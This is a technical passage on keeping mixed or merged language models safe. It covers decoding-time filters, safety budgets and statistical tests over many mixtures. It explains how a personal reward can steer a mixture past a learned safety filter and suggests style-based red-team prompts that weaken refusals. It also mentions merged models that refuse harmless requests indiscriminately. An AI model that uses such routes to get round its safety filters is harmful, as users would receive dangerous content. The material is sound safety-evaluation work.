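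In the earlier example of the playful user, the safety value was 0.99 although the mixture had a 60% chance of a harmful ending. The filter does nothing at that point, but at the token that decides between the two endings, it leaves only the harmless one. The value badly overestimated the mixture's chance of a harmless ending, but it correctly indicated that one existed, which is all the argument requires.

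For the filter to work, the mixture must give at least one permitted token a positive probability. Ordinary language models do this, but many programs sample only from the likeliest few tokens, and if the filter forbids all of those, the program has no token to choose. The filter should therefore run before the program shortens the list. The prompt must also have a value of at least v. Some dangerous prompts will fall below v, and the provider needs a fixed refusal for them. Finally, the filter must run at every token, including the last. If the program cuts responses off at a maximum length, the safety value must score the cut-off text as a finished response.

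The check on the last token prevents harm, and the earlier checks keep a harmless ending possible. A provider with a perfect judge of finished responses could get the same safety by withholding every harmful one. Its users would see more refusals, though, because the mixture could produce a partial response that has no harmless ending.

### What a learned filter lets through

Nobody can compute exact safety values for a real model, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. But the argument still holds if the errors are small enough. If every estimate is within η of the true value, a finished harmful response gets an estimate of at most η, so the filter still blocks it whenever η is less than v. With inexact estimates, the program may run out of permitted tokens, but it can then refuse.

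Actual classifiers don't come with such a bound. Einbinder and colleagues averaged their classifier's scores over the last quarter of each response, when most of the text was available. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier missed 24% of harmful responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, 31% on HH-RLHF and 41% on BeaverTails.

A mixture can make such misses much more common. Suppose the reference model would produce a harmful ending 1% of the time, and the filter permits one in ten of those endings. With the filter, the reference model produces a harmful ending 0.1% of the time. The playfulness reward multiplies the odds of a harmful ending by 148, even after filtering, so the filtered mixture produces one 13% of the time.

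If the filter never blocks a harmless ending, it multiplies the odds of harm by its miss rate. Here the filter cuts those odds from 1.5 to 0.15. To get the mixture's harm rate down to 2%, the miss rate would have to be below 1.4%. A provider that tested the filter only on the reference model would see a harm rate of 0.1% and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The miss rate may also rise, because the classifier was trained on the reference model's responses, few of which would be harmful jokes. If the classifier missed half of the harmful endings that the playful mixture favors, the harm rate would be 43%.

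Einbinder and colleagues tested how well the filter tolerates errors by adding random noise to the safety values. The filter remained safer than the softer rule in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the share of harmless responses never fell by more than 8.5 percentage points. But random noise affects all tokens alike, whereas a personal reward can raise the probability of exactly the tokens the filter gets wrong. A safety margin might absorb small errors. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a toxicity score a set distance below its limit. Its proofs cover an idealized model with a smooth classifier, and it makes no claims about deployed language models.

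Calibration doesn't carry over to a mixture either. It assumes that the harmless responses in the sample are statistically interchangeable with those the filter will screen in use, and a mixture's responses are not. Suppose the reference model opens with a dark joke 2% of the time, that 40% of those responses end harmlessly, and that all its other responses are harmless. A filter with v = 0.5 forbids the joke, which interrupts 0.8% of the model's harmless responses. A playful mixture might open with the joke half the time, with 40% of those responses still ending harmlessly. The same filter would then interrupt 29% of the mixture's harmless responses. The provider could recalibrate on the mixture's responses, but would have to do so for each set of mixing weights.

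The working program also has an exception that weakens the ban. Checking the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the program draws up to 40 candidate tokens and uses the first one that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below the threshold. On HH-RLHF this happened in 68% of responses at the strictest setting and in fewer than 10% at every other setting with 40 candidates. A mixture that strongly favors forbidden tokens would trigger the exception more often. If the permitted tokens had a combined probability of 5%, all 40 draws would fail 13% of the time, and at 1%, 67% of the time. A provider that wants a real ban should replace this exception with a refusal.

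Merging changes a model's hidden states, so a classifier trained on the reference model's hidden states may misread those of the merged model. The provider could run the reference model alongside the merged one and give the classifier the reference model's hidden states, which would roughly double the computation. It could also use a classifier that reads only the text.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) takes this second approach, using a separate guardrail model to check the text after each completed claim. If the claim fails, the program can go back and sample again. Changing the mixture doesn't make the guardrail outdated, as it does a safety value, because the guardrail checks what the text says rather than predicting how a particular model will finish it. The mixture could still favor unsafe claims that the guardrail misses, and the provider would have to hold back each claim until it passed.

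### Keeping a safety budget

InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, tracks how much of the budget τ is left as the text grows. Writing z for the remaining budget and c_t for the cost of token t, the program starts with z₀ = τ and updates it after each token:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ.

The factor γ, 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less, and dividing the remaining budget by γ accounts for this. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, two tokens that cost 4 and 3 leave a budget of 3, which a third token that costs 5 would exceed. With the running example's costs of 0 and 1, any budget below 1 would rule out harm.

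To prove almost-sure safety, Ji and colleagues treat the remaining budget as part of the model's situation, so that the best next token can depend on it. They give running out of budget an infinite penalty, so any policy that might run out with positive probability has an infinite expected penalty. A policy whose expected penalty is finite must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

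The theorem assumes that a token's cost is never negative, so the remaining budget never increases. It also assumes that the model's internal state and the remaining budget together determine the costs and what can happen next. The task score must be bounded and meet some continuity conditions. The requirement of a finite expected cost is easy to satisfy if the model can stop writing immediately at no cost.

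These assumptions don't restrict what the user may want. A provider could use the weighted sum of playfulness and conciseness as the task score, and the proof would still hold as long as that score was bounded. The remaining budget would also stay accurate, because it depends only on the text so far, regardless of who or what wrote it. Both points are inferences from the proof, since Ji and colleagues tested only one reward model and no mixtures.

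When the researchers added budget tracking to two methods that pick one token at a time, it didn't help, because the budget had no influence until it ran out, and by then it was too late to fix the response. InferenceGuard therefore looks ahead by generating 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeping the best quarter, and continuing from those. A second version adds a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts whether a partial response will end within the budget.

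The table shows results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with a budget of 10, for Alpaca-7B and the safety-tuned Beaver-7B-v3.

| Method | Within budget, Alpaca | Within budget, Beaver | Average reward, Alpaca | Average reward, Beaver | Seconds per response, Alpaca | Seconds per response, Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.5% | 75.9% | 6.15 | 5.83 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Search with a fixed multiplier | 50.2% | 87.4% | 6.58 | 8.63 | 32 | 64 |
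| Search with budget tracking | 58.9% | 97.4% | 8.29 | 10.31 | 39 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 99.7% | 7.08 | 10.26 | 65 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% | 6.81 | 10.27 | 71 | 39 |

Budget tracking kept more responses within the budget than a fixed multiplier did, although the multiplier produced a lower average cost on both models. Here too, very safe responses offset harmful ones in the average.

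### Between the theorem and the measurement

If the theorem described the working program, both models would have scored 100%. On Alpaca, about 9% of responses went over the budget.

The program can only choose among the continuations it has sampled. If none of the 128 stays within the budget, it tries once more, avoiding the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts. If the second attempt also fails, it continues with a candidate that is over the budget. Beaver rarely needed this, since three quarters of its responses were already within the budget, compared with 29.5% of Alpaca's.

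A personal mixture could push a safe model toward Alpaca's situation. Ignoring the adjustment on the second try, suppose 5% of the continuations of some dangerous prompt are within the budget. Two batches of 128 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If a playfulness reward lowers that share to 1%, both batches will lack one about 8% of the time. As with value filtering, the provider could fix this by refusing to answer when the search fails.

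The program also departs from the theorem in other ways. It uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one, and the critic can be wrong. The costs may also violate the theorem's requirement that every cost be zero or more, since the average costs in the experiments were often negative (for example, −2.94 for InferenceGuard with the critic on Beaver). Unless the program counts negative costs as zero, a stretch of very harmless text could increase the remaining budget and allow something harmful later.

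Even the 100% for Beaver means only that every response stayed within a budget of 10 on one cost model. The same model guided the search and graded the results, so the evaluation would miss any kind of harm the search missed. These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper, which a journal later published as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (2026).

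### What filtering costs

The two methods differ greatly in speed. The strictest value filter on HH-RLHF generated tokens about a third more slowly than the mildest. InferenceGuard with its critic took 65 times as long as unmodified Alpaca and 33 times as long as unmodified Beaver. That would be too slow for most chat services unless the provider used much more hardware.

A filter can also ruin the text. When Ji and colleagues added their cost model to ARGS, which picks one token at a time, 98.4% of Beaver's responses stayed within the budget, but the average reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01. Many of the responses were short and made no sense. Judged on harm alone, this method would have ranked close to InferenceGuard.

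A filter occasionally makes a harmless response harmful. In one example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asked how to make Molotov cocktails. The unfiltered model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filter rejected a word in the middle of that refusal, and the new continuation began to describe what the device contains. An exact filter would have stopped this continuation before the end, but the learned filter let it pass.

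These methods, like any rule on the output, protect users only where the provider controls decoding. If customers can download a merged model, or the adapters to make one, their only protection is whatever safety training survived the merge.

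## Testing the whole range of mixtures on offer

Even with a filter, the provider has to measure how often its mixtures cause harm. A user can choose any weight between 0 and 1 for the playful component, but each test covers only one.

### How many mixtures, and how many prompts

The simplest remedy is to test a grid of mixtures with weights in steps of 0.1. The grid has 11 mixtures for two components and 66 for three, as mentioned earlier, and 3,003 for six.

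The number of prompts needed for each mixture depends on how sure the provider wants to be. If a mixture's true harm rate is 2%, the probability that it answers n random prompts without a harmful response is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 149. A mixture that gives no harmful response to 149 random prompts therefore has a harm rate below 2%, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the same calculation for a 1% limit requires 299 prompts.

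Testing more mixtures makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Suppose 66 mixtures have harm rates just over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 97% of the time. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted error among the tests. With 66 mixtures, 0.98ⁿ has to be at most 0.05/66, which takes 356 prompts per mixture.

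| Mixtures tested | Prompts each, no harmful response allowed | Prompts each, one allowed | Prompts each, five allowed | Total responses, none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 236 | 523 | 149 |
| 11 | 267 | 374 | 710 | 2,937 |
| 66 | 356 | 473 | 837 | 23,496 |
| 3,003 | 545 | 679 | 1,087 | 1,636,635 |

The correction adds relatively few responses, since going from 66 mixtures to 3,003 raises the number of prompts per mixture by only about half. The total grows mainly because there are more mixtures to test. For a library of 16 components, the same grid would need 891 prompts per mixture and almost three billion responses in total.

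A test that allows no harmful responses needs fewer prompts, but it rejects most acceptable mixtures. A mixture with a true harm rate of 1% passes the 149-prompt test only 22% of the time and the 356-prompt test 3% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, a provider testing a single mixture can allow 12 harmful responses, and the same mixture passes 79% of the time. If the provider tests 66 mixtures with 1,000 prompts each, it can allow only 7 harmful responses per mixture, and this mixture's chance of passing falls to 22%. Raising that chance to about 80% takes roughly 2,700 prompts per mixture.

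Stricter limits require far more prompts. Showing that a single mixture's harm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a harmful response. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem when comparing models before and after tuning. Two thousand runs per model typically produced no failure, which puts an upper limit on each model's failure rate but can't show whether tuning made failures rarer. Measuring both rates directly would have taken a few hundred thousand runs. A provider would need a similar number to find out whether mixing has made a very rare harm more common.

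### One guarantee for many mixtures

The Bonferroni calculation is a special case of Learn then Test, a general method for choosing the settings of a finished model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each setting as a separate hypothesis. For a provider of mixtures, it works like this:

1. List the mixtures to be tested. For each one, start from the assumption that its harm rate is above 2%.
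2. Run every mixture on n prompts and count its harmful responses, k. All the mixtures can share the same prompts, because the method allows their results to be dependent.
3. Calculate a p-value for each mixture, which is the probability of k or fewer harmful responses out of n if the true rate were exactly 2%.
4. Accept the mixtures whose p-values are at most δ/N, where δ is the permitted risk of error and N is the number of mixtures.

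With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted mixture meets the limit. This suits personalization because users can choose among the accepted mixtures for any reason, and the provider can even recommend the one that scored best on the same test prompts. The final test in HC-RLHF covers one finished model, so a provider would need a similar correction to apply it to many mixtures.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (November 2026) uses the same approach to choose the instructions for an automatic safety judge. It tests candidate instructions on malicious examples and keeps those whose rate of missed attacks is acceptably low after a Bonferroni correction. It then compares the usefulness of the remaining instructions on separate, benign examples.

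Bonferroni wastes some of the error allowance δ when the provider has a good idea which mixtures are safest. Fixed sequence testing, another option within Learn then Test, checks the mixtures in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. A sequence can also have several starting points if they share δ.

Suppose the provider runs 11 mixtures of the concise and playful components on 1,000 prompts, with δ = 5%. With a Bonferroni correction, it accepts p-values up to 0.0045. With fixed sequence testing, it starts one sequence at each component, works inward, and accepts p-values up to 0.025.

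| Weight on the playful component | Harmful responses in 1,000 | p-value | Bonferroni | Two sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.0002 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.0007 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.0047 | Reject | Accept |
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.020 | Reject | Accept |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.10 | Reject | Stop |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.47 | Reject | Not tested |
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.15 | Reject | Stop |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.020 | Reject | Accept |
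| 0.8 | 10 | 0.010 | Reject | Accept |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.0019 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | 7 | 0.0007 | Accept | Accept |

Every mixture in this example had an observed harm rate below 2%, but neither method accepts mixtures in the middle of the range. The user who wanted an equal mix would have to use a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, or wait for a larger test.

With three or more components, there is no obvious order in which to test the mixtures, so Pareto Testing learns one from the data. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the test data in two. They use the first part to find the settings that no other setting beats on every objective, and rank them by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then use the second part to test the settings in that order. In experiments on making a text classifier faster while limiting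 its loss of accuracy, there were 6,480 possible settings. Picking a setting without correcting for the number of tests broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. Pareto Testing stayed within the permitted rate, and its settings ran faster than those found by the other methods that did so.

The savings may be smaller for personal mixtures. If each set of weights gives a different trade-off between brevity and wit, no mixture beats another on every objective. The first step then eliminates nothing, though the learned order would still help.

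### Why conformal risk control fits less well

A related method tunes a single dial, such as the strictness of an output rule. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ τ.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next response as harmful, which is the worst case. With 1,000 prompts and a 2% budget, the rule permits 19 harmful responses, compared with 12 for a single test at 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits harm to 2% only on average over repeated calibrations, and any one calibration may pick a setting that exceeds the limit.

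The proof also requires that making the setting stricter never increases the harm on any prompt. A rule that withholds finished responses with high harm scores meets this condition, because a response withheld at one cutoff is also withheld at every stricter one. Einbinder and colleagues met it when they used the method to limit needless interventions, because raising their threshold can only interrupt more of the stored responses. Mixing weights don't meet it, because more weight on the concise component may reduce harm on one prompt and increase it on another.

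Without that condition, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose 66 mixtures each give harmful responses 3% of the time, and the provider refuses everything if none of them passes. Each mixture has about a 2% chance of giving 19 or fewer harmful responses to 1,000 prompts. If the results are independent, at least one mixture will do so about three quarters of the time, and the provider will then serve a mixture that breaks the limit.

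Two papers from 2026 extend the method to such cases. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove that if the fallback setting is within the budget, the expected harm exceeds the budget by at most an amount that depends on the number of settings and prompts. For 100 settings and 10,000 prompts, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points. That is small compared with the budgets of 10% or 20% in their examples, but it would nearly double a 2% limit. The main bound does not depend on how rare harm is, so it is looser than necessary here.

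*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on stability instead, meaning that removing one prompt from the data hardly changes the risk of the chosen setting. One of its results requires that the risk not come close to the limit again at a setting far from the chosen one. A harm rate that rises above 2% and falls again between two safe components could easily violate this condition. Learn then Test doesn't require it and yields a set of mixtures to offer instead of one setting for everyone.

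### What the tests assume about prompts

Learn then Test assumes the test prompts are independent random draws from the requests the system will receive. Asking one question 149 times doesn't satisfy this assumption, even if the responses differ.

Personalization makes the assumption harder to meet, since playful users probably ask for more jokes. The provider could compensate by giving joke requests more weight in the test. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee for this, but it requires knowing how much more common each kind of request is in use than in the test. The correction for chance also grows in proportion to the largest of these ratios. If some requests are five times as common among playful users as in the test set, keeping the correction the same size takes about 25 times as many prompts.

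Tests should also use the same decoding settings as the deployed model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled a model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. One sample contained no harmful responses and the other contained four. If a provider lets users adjust the temperature, the test grid should cover a range of temperatures as well as mixtures.

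Errors in the harm labels would also bias the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes methods that combine many automatic labels with a smaller number of reliable ones, using the reliable labels to correct the automatic judge's bias.

### Between the tested weights

Tests at weights of 0.3 and 0.4 don't establish the harm rate at 0.35 unless the provider also assumes a maximum rate of change between them. Suppose the harm rate never changes by more than 1 percentage point when the weight changes by 0.1. Every untested mixture of two components is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its harm rate is at most half a point higher. The provider can then offer the whole range if all 11 tested mixtures have harm rates below 1.5%. Showing this takes 357 prompts per mixture with no harmful responses, instead of the 267 needed for a 2%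 limit. If the rate could change by 4 points per step, the allowance for untested mixtures would use up the entire 2%.

Some evidence suggests that safety changes smoothly near an aligned model. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" after measuring how safety changes when a model's weights move in a chosen direction, including along the line to another model. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as a region around the model in which safety holds up against limited changes in random directions. But a component tuned for playfulness doesn't lie in a random direction, and the merges by Hu and colleagues lost much of their safety within the first tenth of the line. It is safest to measure the line between the actual components, with a finer grid wherever the harm rate changes quickly.

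For logit mixing, the provider can estimate the slope directly. If whole responses have probabilities proportional to π₁^(1−w)π₂^w, then on each prompt

slope of the harm rate = Cov(harm, log(π₂/π₁)),

where the covariance is over the mixture's responses at weight w. At w = 0, those are the concise component's own responses, which the provider has already graded. It only has to compute the playful component's probability for each one. In the earlier example with three possible responses, this gives a slope of 0.18, or 1.8 points for the first 0.1 of weight. The actual rate at w = 0.1 is 4.9%, up from 2%, so the slope understates the increase but would have warned the provider before it ran a single mixture. For token-by-token mixing the formula is only approximate, and merging has no equally simple version.

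### What to offer users

The provider could offer only a short list of tested mixtures and give each user the nearest one. With two components and steps of 0.1, the list would have 11 mixtures, and no user's weight would be off by more than 0.05. The guarantee would then cover exactly the mixtures users get. Testing 11 mixtures takes only a few thousand responses, few enough for people to grade, and the tests are easy to repeat after an update.

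A random draw among accepted settings, like the one that works for components, can also serve intermediate preferences. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues show that the guarantee survives such a draw. A user who wants a weight of 0.25 could get 0.2 in half of all conversations and 0.3 in the other half, and would hardly notice the difference. This method needs no assumption about smoothness. Someone who wants 0.5 when only 0.3 and 0.7 have passed would notice the switching more.

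Another option is to approve a region, such as all playful weights from 0 to 0.3. Users get a continuous slider, and the provider doesn't have to run a test whenever someone moves it. This is reasonable for two or three components if the measured harm rates are well below the limit and change slowly. Its weakness is that it assumes harm rates change smoothly between the tested mixtures, which gets harder to check as components are added.

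With a large library, the provider has little choice but to test each mixture when it creates it. This also suits systems like the one by Shen and colleagues, where nobody knows a user's weights beforehand. If the provider doesn't know how many mixtures there will be, it can give the i-th test an error allowance of δ/(i(i + 1)) instead of dividing the permitted error equally. The allowances add up to at most δ however many tests follow. The thousandth mixture then needs 833 prompts without a harmful response, and the millionth needs 1,516.

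That is feasible with automatic grading, though the user has to wait or start with a mixture that has already passed. Every attempt has to count as a new test, because a provider that keeps slightly adjusting a failed mixture and retesting it without counting the failures will eventually approve an unsafe one by chance. Stopping a test as soon as the results look good causes a similar error. Farzaneh and Simeone describe sequential tests that remain valid at any stopping time and often need fewer responses.

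A much smaller test would pair each of 149 prompts with a randomly chosen mixture. If none of the responses were harmful, the average harm rate over all mixtures would be below 2% with 95% confidence. But if one mixture in a hundred were harmful half the time, it would add only half a percentage point to that average, so a system could pass this test and still give some users that mixture.

### Which prompts to include

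Random prompts are necessary to support a claim about everyday use, but most of them would never reveal a problem. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind, and finds that it depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to the test. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response, where an unsafe model is harmful 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. An attack that works 90% of the time on both kinds of model provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

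The most revealing prompts for a mixture are likely to be those on which its components disagree. The provider can run both components on a large pool of requests and select those that one refuses and the other answers. With logit mixing, it can also look for prompts where the components' probabilities overlap little, which permits a higher harm rate. Some test responses should be long, because small disagreements accumulate from token to token.

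The test also needs harmful requests that call for a personal style. Asking for a comic sketch in which a chemist explains a poison can make the playful component less likely to refuse, and asking for the instructions in one line can do the same for the concise component. The components' ordinary safety tests may not have included such requests. Some prompts should ask for both styles at once, such as a one-line joke that contains the instructions, because a mixture favors responses that suit both components.

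The provider shouldn't pool these prompts with the random ones, because the combined harm rate would describe neither everyday use nor the difficult cases. It could set a separate limit for each group, say 2% for random prompts and 5% for prompts on which the components disagree. Learn then Test tests both limits by using the larger of the two p-values for each mixture, with no further correction. Limits for separate subjects work the same way and would catch a mixture that is harmful only when people ask about poisons.

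### Signs of failure

The clearest warning is a harm rate that peaks between two safe endpoints, as in the one-parameter example of merging. In the table of 11 mixtures above, the count rises from 6 to 19 and falls back to 7. This steady rise and fall is stronger evidence of a real peak than a single high count would be. If 66 mixtures all had a true harm rate of 1% and each were tested on 1,000 prompts, the highest count would typically be around 18 by chance. The provider should therefore test the suspicious mixture and its neighbors again on new prompts.

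A sudden change close to one endpoint is another bad sign, because a coarse grid may miss most of it. It is also a bad sign if the model starts answering more harmless requests that sound dangerous, as happened alongside higher harm rates in some of the merges by Yang and colleagues.

The total can also hide a change in what the model can do. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) used four common methods to merge a version of Gemma-3-1B trained to classify harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them. The two sets of changes were nearly at right angles, so they hardly conflicted geometrically, but refusal still overwrote the ability to recognize harm. The paper therefore measured separately how well a model classified harmful prompts, how well it resisted attacks, and how often it answered harmless requests. A provider that recorded only refusals could mistake a mixture that refuses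 indiscriminately for a safe one.
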